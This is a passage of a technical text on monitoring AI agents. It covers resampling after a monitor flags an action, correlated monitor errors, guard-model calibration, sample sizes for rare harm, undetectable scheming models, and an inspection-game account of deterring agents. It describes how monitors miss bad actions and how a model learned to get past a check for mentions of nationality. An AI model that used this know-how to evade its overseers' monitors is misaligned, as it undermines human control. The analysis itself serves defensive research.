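Some parts of a computer, such as a project folder under version control, come closer to having a safe set. Elsewhere, a system could use the test from model predictive shielding and check before each command whether it could still restore everything afterwards. If the server has no copy of the old branches, the system can make one and then let the deletion run. The same test would stop the agent from sending a confidential file to an outside address, because a backup can't undo the disclosure.

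## Drawing another action from the same model

When the monitor flags the branch deletion, a system that uses resampling removes the proposal from the agent's context and asks the same model for another action. If the monitor accepts the new proposal, the system runs it. Otherwise the system draws again, up to a limit of N draws, and then blocks the action or asks the user. Unlike an agent that revises its work after feedback, the model gets no information about the rejection, so the second proposal differs from the first only by chance. Resampling doesn't need a measure of distance between commands or a verified backup controller.

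### The formula and its ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for how often drawing again ends with a good action. Let p be the probability that a single draw is good, meaning both harmless and useful. The monitor accepts a share t of good draws and a share f of bad ones, so f is its miss rate. On each draw, it accepts a good action with probability a = tp and an action of either kind with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

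A good action runs on the first draw with probability a. It runs on the second with probability (1 − s)a, because the monitor must first reject something, on the third with probability (1 − s)²a, and so on. Adding up N of these terms gives

P(good action within N draws) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted actions that are good, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the monitor accepts an action within N draws, and it approaches 1 as N grows. More draws therefore can't raise the probability that a good action runs above a/s. Replacing a in the numerator with f(1 − p) gives the probability that a bad action runs.

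Iyengar's formula describes a system that draws all N candidates and picks one at random from those the monitor accepts. The proof shows that this is equivalent to putting the candidates in a random order and taking the first accepted one. A system that draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first accepted one therefore does equally well, usually with fewer draws.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the limit on 144 pairs of language models, in which one model solved problems and the other judged its answers. The solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. The limit minus the solver's own accuracy predicted the measured improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

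### A routine task and a risky one

Suppose the monitor accepts 95% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. On a routine task, 90% of the model's proposed actions are good. On a risky task, only 10% are good, perhaps because the request is vague.

| Draws allowed | Routine: good | Routine: bad | Routine: no action | Risky: good | Risky: bad | Risky: no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
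| 3 | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Unlimited | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |

On the routine task, resampling raises how often the user gets a good action from 85.5% to 97.7%, while bad actions rise only from 2.0% to 2.3%. On the risky task, resampling raises bad actions from 18% to about 65%.

For each task, the ratio of good to bad actions is the same in every row, about 43 to 1 on the routine task and 1 to 2 on the risky one. Resampling turns blocked attempts into actions in the same ratio. With this monitor, resampling therefore recovers usefulness but not safety, and it is dangerous where the model keeps proposing bad actions.

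Drawing again can still improve safety indirectly, by making a stricter monitor practical. Suppose the team lowers the threshold until the monitor accepts only 70% of good actions and 2% of bad ones. With a single draw, the system would block more than a third of the actions on routine tasks, which few users would tolerate. With three draws, a routine task ends in a good action 94.7% of the time and a bad one 0.3% of the time. On the risky task, switching from the lenient monitor with one draw to the stricter monitor with three reduces the rate of bad actions from 18% to 4.9% and doubles the rate of good ones to 19%.

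Iyengar found the same pattern with real software problems, where a language model scored each proposed fix. When the agent had one attempt, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method chose no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

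A system can also draw several actions and run the one with the lowest suspicion score. How well this can work depends on the monitor's accuracy on the actions it scores as least suspicious, which may be better or worse than its average accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the answer with the best score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among accepted answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer with the best score was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge's verdict.

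### Draws that fail together

The formula assumes that draws are independent once the task is fixed, and real tasks differ widely in p. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averages a 27% success rate per try on one set of 128 competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Using the measured rate for each problem, Iyengar puts the figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Switching models gives only limited help, because different models can struggle with the same problems. A second model, Gemma-7B, had trouble with many of the problems that Llama did, and both models solved 38 of them less than 5% of the time.

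Another action drawn from the same agent also starts from the same context, including any false premise in it. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in 2026, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Another action drawn from Claude would have started from the same mistaken instructions.

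How the risk is spread across tasks matters a great deal in the running example. Suppose every draw on every task has the same 0.2% chance of being harmful, or that all the risk comes from 25 tasks on which 80% of the model's proposals are harmful. The monitor produces about the same flags in both cases, and each mistake loses as much time as before.

| Response to a flag | Minutes lost to wrong blocks | Minutes lost to harm, even risk | Minutes lost to harm, concentrated risk |
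|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Draw once more, then block | 10 | 2,000 | 3,400 |
| Draw until the monitor accepts | 0 | 2,000 | 7,200 |

If the risk is spread evenly, resampling saves all 1,000 minutes and adds only about 24 minutes of harm, too little to show in the table. If it is concentrated, even one extra draw does more harm than good. Concentrated risk seems more realistic, since a model that proposes deleting the remote branches once has probably misunderstood the request and will propose it again.

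How much a second draw differs from the first also varies. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. On average, two runs of the same task were 87% similar in which tools the agent used and in what order, but only 69% similar in the inputs it gave those tools. A second draw of the branch deletion will therefore often be another deletion, though perhaps with a different list of branches.

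### Why later draws are riskier

Because tasks differ, a rejection is evidence about the task. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan explained this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), two years before Iyengar's formula. They studied programming problems on which a model keeps writing solutions until one passes a basic set of tests, and they used a much larger set to check which accepted solutions worked.

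Their simple model of the process divides tasks into easy and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Llama solves the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers lead to the following probabilities for each attempt, given that the tests rejected all earlier ones.

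| Attempt | Task is hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

An accepted solution is less trustworthy on the third attempt than on the first, even though the tests are just as strict, because most of the easy tasks have already dropped out.

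So even if extra draws took no time or compute, another draw is worthwhile only if the probability that an accepted action would be bad is below the two-way threshold for blocking. If a wrong solution does as much damage as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50% and the system should stop after two attempts. At the 33% threshold for an edit that version control can undo, it should stop after one. At the 1% threshold for the branch deletion, it shouldn't run even the first accepted proposal from a model and monitor this unreliable.

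Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best number of attempts, using 200 solutions per problem. When a wrong solution was four times as bad as a correct one was good, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At other ratios, it was often below ten. However, error rates rose much more slowly with further attempts for some models than for others, and they couldn't explain why. Claude Code and Codex stop after three denials, which looks sensible by this standard, although those agents get feedback between attempts.

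People checking answers by hand have found the same rise. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues had experts review mathematical solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of solutions to problems that had taken the model two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models reviewing such solutions found at most about half as many errors. A team that uses another model to estimate f may therefore put the ceiling too high.

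*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that when many tasks share one budget of draws, giving most of them to the tasks that keep failing is often a mistake. If the check is perfect, one more draw after k others raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single draw succeeds. This gain is small both for tasks the model nearly always gets right and for those it nearly always gets wrong. On workloads that the model mostly fails, the best published rule that favours harder tasks achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement over an equal split. Using past results on the same tasks to allocate draws can work much better, but Bae found that this advantage almost disappears if the check accepts 5% of wrong answers.

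### Monitors that miss the same things

One remedy is to add more monitors, which would reduce f quickly if their mistakes were independent. If three such monitors each accept 20% of bad actions, only 0.8% of bad actions get past all three.

Real monitors make many of the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra verdicts lower the ceiling whenever they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. On GPQA, they cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and, with 64 draws, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. Because the effect can go either way, a team has to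 measure it for its own monitor and tasks.

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. With r = 0.39, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

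Better models don't solve this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors (r) was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were much less correlated between these leading models and small open ones (0.07), so a weaker monitor of a different kind could add more information than a second strong one. But it can also add mistakes of its own. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger panel that included the small models.

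The agent's own model may be the worst choice of monitor. Lu and colleagues found that models that are good at solving problems are more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than identical actions not attributed to them. The bias is often much weaker when developers test a monitor on another model's actions, so these tests can make self-monitoring look better than it is.

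The monitor's miss rate can also change when only the agent changes. In Iyengar's data, 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed a fixed set of programming tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch, so a team that upgrades its agent should measure the monitor's miss rate again.

Resampling also gives a bad command more chances to pass if the monitor's verdicts vary at random. A monitor that accepts a particular bad command 20% of the time has a 67% chance of accepting it at least once in five independent checks. The system can prevent this by storing each rejection and reapplying it whenever the model proposes the same command.

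### What disagreement between draws can reveal

Comparing several draws provides information even before the monitor has looked at them. If the model proposes deleting remote branches in one draw, deleting only local branches in another, and asking the user in a third, it is probably unsure what the user wants.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through several documents. When a model's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time. When they followed four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Much of this gap arises because hard questions cause both disagreement between runs and errors, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap almost disappeared when Mehta controlled for difficulty. The effect of difficulty matters less for a monitor, which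 only has to detect that something may be wrong. Disagreement also predicted failures better than the models' stated confidence, which was close to useless.

The experiment suggests that a system should treat disagreement between runs as a reason to stop. Taking the majority answer from three runs added at most 2 points of accuracy. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to between 87% and 88% for three of the four models, an improvement of 6 to 14 points, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. An agent would escalate such cases, and the three runs would take three times as much computation as one.

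It matters which part of the action differs. Yagubyan found that agents were right 90% of the time on tasks where their runs used nearly the same tools in the same order, and 61% of the time on the others. Differences in the inputs to the tools didn't predict failure, since many were only changes of wording, such as a differently phrased search. But they matter for the branch deletion, where the input is the list of branches to delete. In the study, inputs also varied more when the request was vague, so draws that name different branches are a good reason to ask the user, and the system can offer the different lists as options.

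Agreement among draws is much weaker evidence that an action is safe. On 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, a model followed nearly the same path every time and was wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, compared with 25% for the less consistent Llama 3.1 70B. In a medical case study in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even with benchmark scores controlled for. If ten draws all delete the same remote branches, the model has settled on one reading of the request, which may be wrong.

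## How far the monitor's probabilities can be trusted

A suspicion score of 15% should mean that 15 of every 100 actions with that score are harmful. The formulas for blocking, escalating and grading a response all assume this. Real scores are often far from the true rate of harm, but some responses depend on accurate scores much more than others.

### Ranking and calibration

A monitor ranks actions well if harmful ones tend to score above harmless ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 50% for a monitor that guesses and 100% for one that always scores the harmful action higher. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector of hijacked sessions, and its AUROC was 88%.

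Calibration is how closely a monitor's scores match the actual frequency of harmful actions. If all the scores are ten times too high, the monitor's ranking of actions is unaffected but its calibration is poor. Conversely, a monitor that scores every action in the running example at 0.2% is perfectly calibrated, because 20 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, but it can't tell those 20 from the rest.

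To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its actions that turned out harmful. The average gap, weighted by the size of the bins, is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (bin's share of all actions) × |average score − share harmful|

The ECE can be low even when the monitor makes large errors on rare cases. Suppose the monitor gives each of the 118 flagged actions a 90% probability of being harmful, when only 15% of them are, and gives accurate probabilities for all the others. The ECE is only 0.9%, because flagged actions make up just over 1% of the total.

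A common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which raises the odds of harm to a fixed power chosen using labelled examples. *UniGuard* (2026) notes that this can reduce overconfidence without changing the predicted class. That is true when the monitor flags actions it scores above 50%, but with a threshold of 1% the decision can change. For example, a power of one half turns a score of 0.5% into 6.6%, so the system would block the action unless the team also moved the threshold.

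### What a wrong score costs

An all-or-nothing response works well if the monitor ranks actions correctly and the team sets the threshold in the right place. If the monitor overstates the odds of harm tenfold for every action, the team can raise the threshold from 1% to about 9% and get exactly the decisions that correct scores would have produced. With a continuous response, every score determines how strong the response is, so the team would have to correct the scores across the whole range.

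But a threshold is less sensitive only to some errors. The next table uses the earlier figures of H = 1000 minutes and B = 10, with squared losses, so it applies to actions that the system can partly cut. The added loss is the rule's loss with the wrong probability minus its loss with the correct one.

| True probability | Monitor's score | Threshold: right choice → actual choice | Added loss, minutes | Strength: best → actual | Added loss, minutes |
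|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | allow → block | 5.0 | 0.33 → 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | block → block | 0 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.5% | block → allow | 40.5 | 0.84 → 0.33 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 2% | block → block | 0 | 0.99 → 0.67 | 51.4 |

When the true probability is 1% and the monitor's score is 10%, the threshold still leads to the right decision, but the graded response is much too strong. When the true probability is 0.5% and the score is 2%, the threshold blocks an action it should allow, and the graded response's error adds only a third as much as the threshold's.

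Underestimates do the most damage, and an all-or-nothing block is safer against them than a graded response only when the score stays above the threshold. If the true probability of harm is 5% and the score is 0.5%, the threshold lets all the harm through, while the graded response still removes more than half of it. If the true probability is 50% and the score is 2%, a block removes all the harm, but the graded response leaves about a tenth of it, which is a lot when half of such actions are harmful.

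The advantage of needing only one threshold also depends on the actions having similar stakes. The branch deletion has a threshold of 1%, an edit that version control can undo has a threshold of 33%, and escalation to a perfect reviewer adds thresholds at 0.2% and 80%. A system that uses all of these needs either correct probabilities near each threshold or enough labelled examples of each kind of action to set each threshold separately.

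### Good classifiers with poor probabilities

Guard models, which classify the prompts and answers in a chat as safe or unsafe, show how much a model's ranking performance can differ from its calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on public safety benchmarks, and five of the results follow. The ranking score is AUPRC, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe text caught, across all thresholds. Log loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

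| Guard model | Ranking score (higher is better) | ECE | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard | 90.6 | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranked text best of the 13 models, but seven others had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its 13.8%. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high, which suggests that it gives far more wrong answers with probabilities close to 100%. Such mistakes are serious for an agent, because a threshold or a graded response will do little about a harmful command that the monitor rates as almost certainly safe.

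LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that helps it fill in the words better, so its score draws on the whole text. Most guard models instead read the text and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues found that other guard models' scores often jumped to near certainty at a single suspicious phrase.

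Even so, the best ECE in the comparison is almost nine times the 1% threshold for the branch deletion. ECE is an average over the whole range, so it doesn't measure the error near 1%, but an ECE this high gives no reason to expect the precision that the deletion would need.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guard model to predict a probability from the start. They took the first few words of a model's answer, let the model finish it 16 times, had a second model judge each version, and used the share of unsafe endings as the training target. Across three chat models and three sets of prompts, this cut the average ECE by 71.9% and the average Brier score by 79.6% relative to the best alternative. With one chat model and one set of prompts, the ECE fell from 9.8% to 2.5%.

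The comparison favours ProbGuard, since most alternatives classify text and don't forecast how an unfinished answer will end. The targets are also too coarse to measure rare harm. In a test against labels from human-made datasets, the second model classified 5.8% of safe answers as unsafe. If its error rate is the same here, an opening that always led to a safe answer would have an average target of about 6%. And when the true risk is 1%, all 16 endings will be safe 85% of the time. ProbGuard's probabilities can therefore be right to within a few percentage points and still be of little help in setting a threshold at 1%.

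The same experiments show that a threshold can stop most harmful answers even when the monitor's probabilities are badly calibrated. Llama Guard 3 was very badly calibrated for this purpose, with an ECE of 42% in the example above. Huang and colleagues tuned a threshold for each guard model on separate data, then tried to extract harmful answers from the chat model. About 46% of the attempts succeeded with no guard, 2.4% with Llama Guard 3 and 0.8% with ProbGuard. These attempts included no harmless requests, so the result doesn't show how many good answers each threshold would have stopped.

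### Moving the cut

A monitor can rank actions perfectly and still make useless decisions. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models that sometimes correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. To find out whether the models still had the relevant information when choosing an action, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probe on a model's activity while it judged a proposed action, then applied it while the same model chose what to do next.

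| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old cut | Balanced accuracy, new cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 50.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 99.7% | 52.1% | 92.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe cases and the accuracy on unsafe ones. If the monitor scores every unsafe case above every safe one, a balanced accuracy of 50% means that all the cases fell on the same side of the threshold. The change of task had shifted all the scores, and a new threshold corrected nearly all the errors. Chen and colleagues needed only 12 labelled scenarios to set the new threshold. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them made little difference.

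The table comes from a fairly easy test at selected layers of each model. On kinds of scenario that the probe hadn't seen in training, its best AUROC was 87.5% for Qwen, 84.0% for Gemma and 75.6% for Mistral. Changing the threshold can't correct mistakes in the probe's ranking.

Moving the threshold is also impossible if nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that reasons before its verdict with one that gives only a label. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1. When limited to a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. The label-only model had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The second stage of Claude Code's auto mode also reasons before it decides. A monitor that reasons first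 may be very accurate and still provide no usable scale for a graded response.

A team can place a cut without treating the scores as probabilities at all. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a monitor that checks an answer or conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time its safety score falls below a fixed cut. To choose the cut, they ran the monitor on n harmless examples and picked the strictest setting that satisfied

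(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 999 harmless examples and a target of 5%, the threshold can be set to allow up to 49 false alarms on those examples. The false-alarm rate in use then averages at most 5% across possible sets of examples, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. A stricter version keeps the rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence, but it requires a threshold that flags fewer cases.

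The rate applies to the whole answer or conversation, however many checks it contains. This would help in long agent sessions, where even a low false-positive rate per action leads to frequent false blocks.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple rule, a single cutoff, with tests that combine evidence from every step. On mathematical problems, the combined tests sometimes caught more wrong answers, but the single cutoff caught them earlier, after about half of the solution. The quality of the score mattered much more than the choice of rule. With a target false-alarm rate of 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers when a separate model scored each step, but only about half when the score came from the model's own confidence in its words.

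### A score that chooses between responses

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibrated score to decide how strongly to respond. It checks an agent's plan before any of it runs. Nine fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions or irreversible steps, and a separate scan searches the commands for passwords and sensitive files. A small statistical model also estimates the probability that the plan is unsafe.

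If NEXUS finds two or more critical problems, it blocks the plan. If it finds exactly one, it blocks the plan when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user. Less severe problems lead to a question or a request for revision. A plan with no problems runs unless its score is at least 0.70, in which case the user decides.

On 128 artificial test cases, NEXUS chose the right response 36.7% of the time with the rules alone and 64.1% of the time with the score added. The whole improvement came from 35 plans for which the response correctly changed from a question to a block. The score didn't help NEXUS detect more unsafe plans.

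Hossain and colleagues had calibrated the score with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. This reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.5% to 1.3%. They regard calibration as the basis of the better decisions, but their comparison doesn't show this, because the baseline had no score. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so a suitable threshold on the raw scores would have produced the same 35 blocks. A rule that blocked every plan with a critical problem would also have got those 35 right.

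The test set may overlap with the training data, because the stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491, but the benchmark has only 428 cases. On a harder set of 200 cases, written without reference to the rules, NEXUS chose the right response 43.5% of the time. Of the 71 plans it should have blocked, it blocked 30, sent 35 to the user and let 6 run. Even a good probability of harm doesn't indicate whether a plan has a harmless part worth keeping, and NEXUS never asked for a revision, although 40 plans needed one.

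### How many cases it takes to show that harm is rare

Suppose a team wants to let all actions with low scores run, and needs to show that fewer than 0.1% of them are harmful. It picks n of them at random and checks each one. If the true rate is p, the probability that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when p is 0.1%:

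n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches the same number for errors in reading documents. Under the rule of three, a convenient approximation, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence after n error-free cases is about 3/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying agents, traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson's 1934 work.

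At 2 minutes per action, checking 2,995 actions takes about 100 hours. The check can also fail even when the monitor is good enough. In the running example, about 0.02% of unflagged actions are harmful, well below the limit, but a sample of 2,995 has only about a 55% chance of containing none. If the sample contained one harmful action, the team would need to check about 4,700 actions in total and find no others.

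The cases also have to be independent. Cases drawn from 15 sessions of 200 actions each may repeat the same few situations, which would make them much weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases.

Some systems let an agent act alone after ten approvals in a row, but a sample that small can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) also shows that even a 0.5% failure rate per action gives a more than 99% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions.

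A safety test that finds no harm is less informative when harm is rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts in which the model does nothing harmful. This result multiplies the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but it multiplies the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by only 1.3.

Estimating the share of harmful actions takes far fewer labels at high scores than at low ones. If the team checks 200 flags and finds 30 harmful, it can estimate the true share at roughly 10% to 20%, and any value in that range leads to blocking the branch deletion. At low scores, showing that the share is below a threshold of 1% takes about 300 checked cases with none harmful. For an action 100 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.01%, and the number of cases rises to about 30,000. A continuous response needs estimates like these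 in every band of scores where its strength changes much.

Harmful examples are scarce too. Schirmer and colleagues' method can also limit the miss rate, but it uses only harmful examples to do so. For a target of 1%, it needs at least 99 of them, even if the monitor catches every one. If one action in 500 is harmful, a team would have to label about 50,000 random actions to find that many.

Testers can gather evidence of a model's overall safety faster by creating harmful cases on purpose. Kaur shows that if they can draw harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. But these cases can't show how often actions that score 2% in daily use are harmful, because testers choose them for their difficulty rather than sampling them at their natural frequency.

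### When the work changes

Even a well-calibrated score can become wrong when harmful actions are more or less common than in the test data. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities are based on the assumption that safe and unsafe text are equally common. Suppose a monitor built on that assumption is otherwise perfectly calibrated and gives an action a 99% probability of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. In the running example, the odds of harm before anyone looks at the action are 20 to 9,980. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of about 17%.

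This change doesn't alter how the monitor ranks actions, so a team that knows the new rate of harm can easily adjust its threshold. For the branch deletion, the threshold of a 1% probability of harm corresponds to a score of 83% from the same monitor. Blocking everything that scores above 1% would stop a great deal of harmless work.

A change in the kind of work is harder to correct for. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard's expected calibration error was 3% on one set of answers and 27% on a set of prompts. LLaDA-Guard's ranged from 2% to 16%. One of the harder sets for both contained harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. The probabilities from an agent's monitor could also become less reliable when a team that mostly edited documents starts managing servers.

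*UniGuard* describes contextual calibration, a correction that takes little work. Researchers give the monitor an input with no content, such as "N/A", to see which verdict it favours, then adjust its other scores to cancel that bias. This can remove a constant bias, but it can't supply facts the monitor lacks, such as that deleting scratch files on a particular server is routine.

The response to a suspicious action can also change the data. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that approvals measure an agent's failure rate under review, but the operator needs the rate without review. A monitor that blocks actions creates a related gap, because the team can see the results of the commands that ran but has to judge the blocked ones by inspection.

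*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a testing method that keeps a running upper limit on the probability that the next input will cause a failure unlike any seen so far. Testing stops once that limit is low enough. In its simplest form, the guarantee requires independent inputs from one fixed source, so it too would no longer hold when the team moved from documents to servers.

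### Why a scheming model may leave no examples

A team can at least collect more data on honest mistakes, but a scheming model may behave well while the team collects it. If the model would destroy a colleague's work only in a rare situation that no test reproduces, 3,000 clean cases provide no evidence about what it would do there. Kaur adds that if a model follows a single policy whenever it detects a test, the tests can reveal only how that policy behaves, however many the team runs.

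Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Artificial examples might fill the gap, but it is hard to know whether they resemble real ones.

In one of their cases, other researchers had trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the check for mentions of nationality. It may have planned this as a deception, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing more harshly about some people. A detector that recognises one of these might not recognise the other.

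Other common substitutes have similar problems. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be acting out a story, and one trained to misbehave at a trigger phrase may be reacting by reflex. Smith and colleagues still consider such examples useful, along with labels based on a model's written reasoning, which they consider sound for current models. But they doubt that any of these is enough alone.

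An action monitor avoids part of this difficulty because it can learn from labels of harm instead of intent. Anyone can check whether a deletion destroyed unfinished work without knowing why the agent proposed it. But the monitor's probabilities still depend on how often harm appears in the labelled data. If all the labelled harm came from honest mistakes, a score of 0.1% means that honest mistakes are rare among such actions, and it doesn't account for what a scheming model would do.

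The team then has to estimate part of the probability by judgment. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is scheming, and that a scheming agent would make 20% of its low-scoring irreversible commands harmful. The probability of harm for such a command is then at least 0.2%, however low the monitor's score. This is below the 1% threshold for the branch deletion, so it makes no difference there. A command that could do ten times as much damage has a threshold of 0.1%, so the system should block it or ask a human even when the monitor gives it a low score.

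## When the model adapts to the response

Nearly every calculation so far assumes that the agent proposes the same actions however the system responds. A model that anticipates the response may propose different actions. The response then affects which actions the agent attempts, as well as which ones run.

### An inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether someone is following a rule that they have a reason to break. Suppose an agent gains G if a harmful action gets past the monitor and loses L if the monitor catches it. Let q be the catch rate, which is one minus the miss rate. An attempt then brings the agent (1 − q)G − qL on average, and behaving well brings zero, so an attempt is a bad bet when

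q > G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 4, the monitor deters the agent if it catches more than 20% of harmful actions. If the agent loses only 0.25 when caught, the monitor has to catch more than 80%. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for states that might secretly break an arms control treaty.

Mild responses therefore deter less. A plain block denies the agent its gain but takes nothing else away, so L is zero and the agent may as well try every time. The block still prevents most of the harm, but it doesn't discourage the attempts. A revision can deter even less, because the agent may keep part of what it wanted. If the revision leaves a share r of the gain, the condition becomes

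q > G / (G(1 − r) + L)

With L = 0.25, a revision that leaves 10% of the gain raises the required catch rate from 80% to 87%. If it leaves 30%, even a perfect monitor can't deter the agent.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an agent that may lose L anyway has less to gain from behaving well. If the agent also loses L after a false alarm, and α is the false-positive rate, the required catch rate is (G + αL)/(G + L). With L = 4, this is about 21% when α is 1%, but 51% when α is 39%, the rate Abbasi and colleagues found on their hardest harmless sessions.

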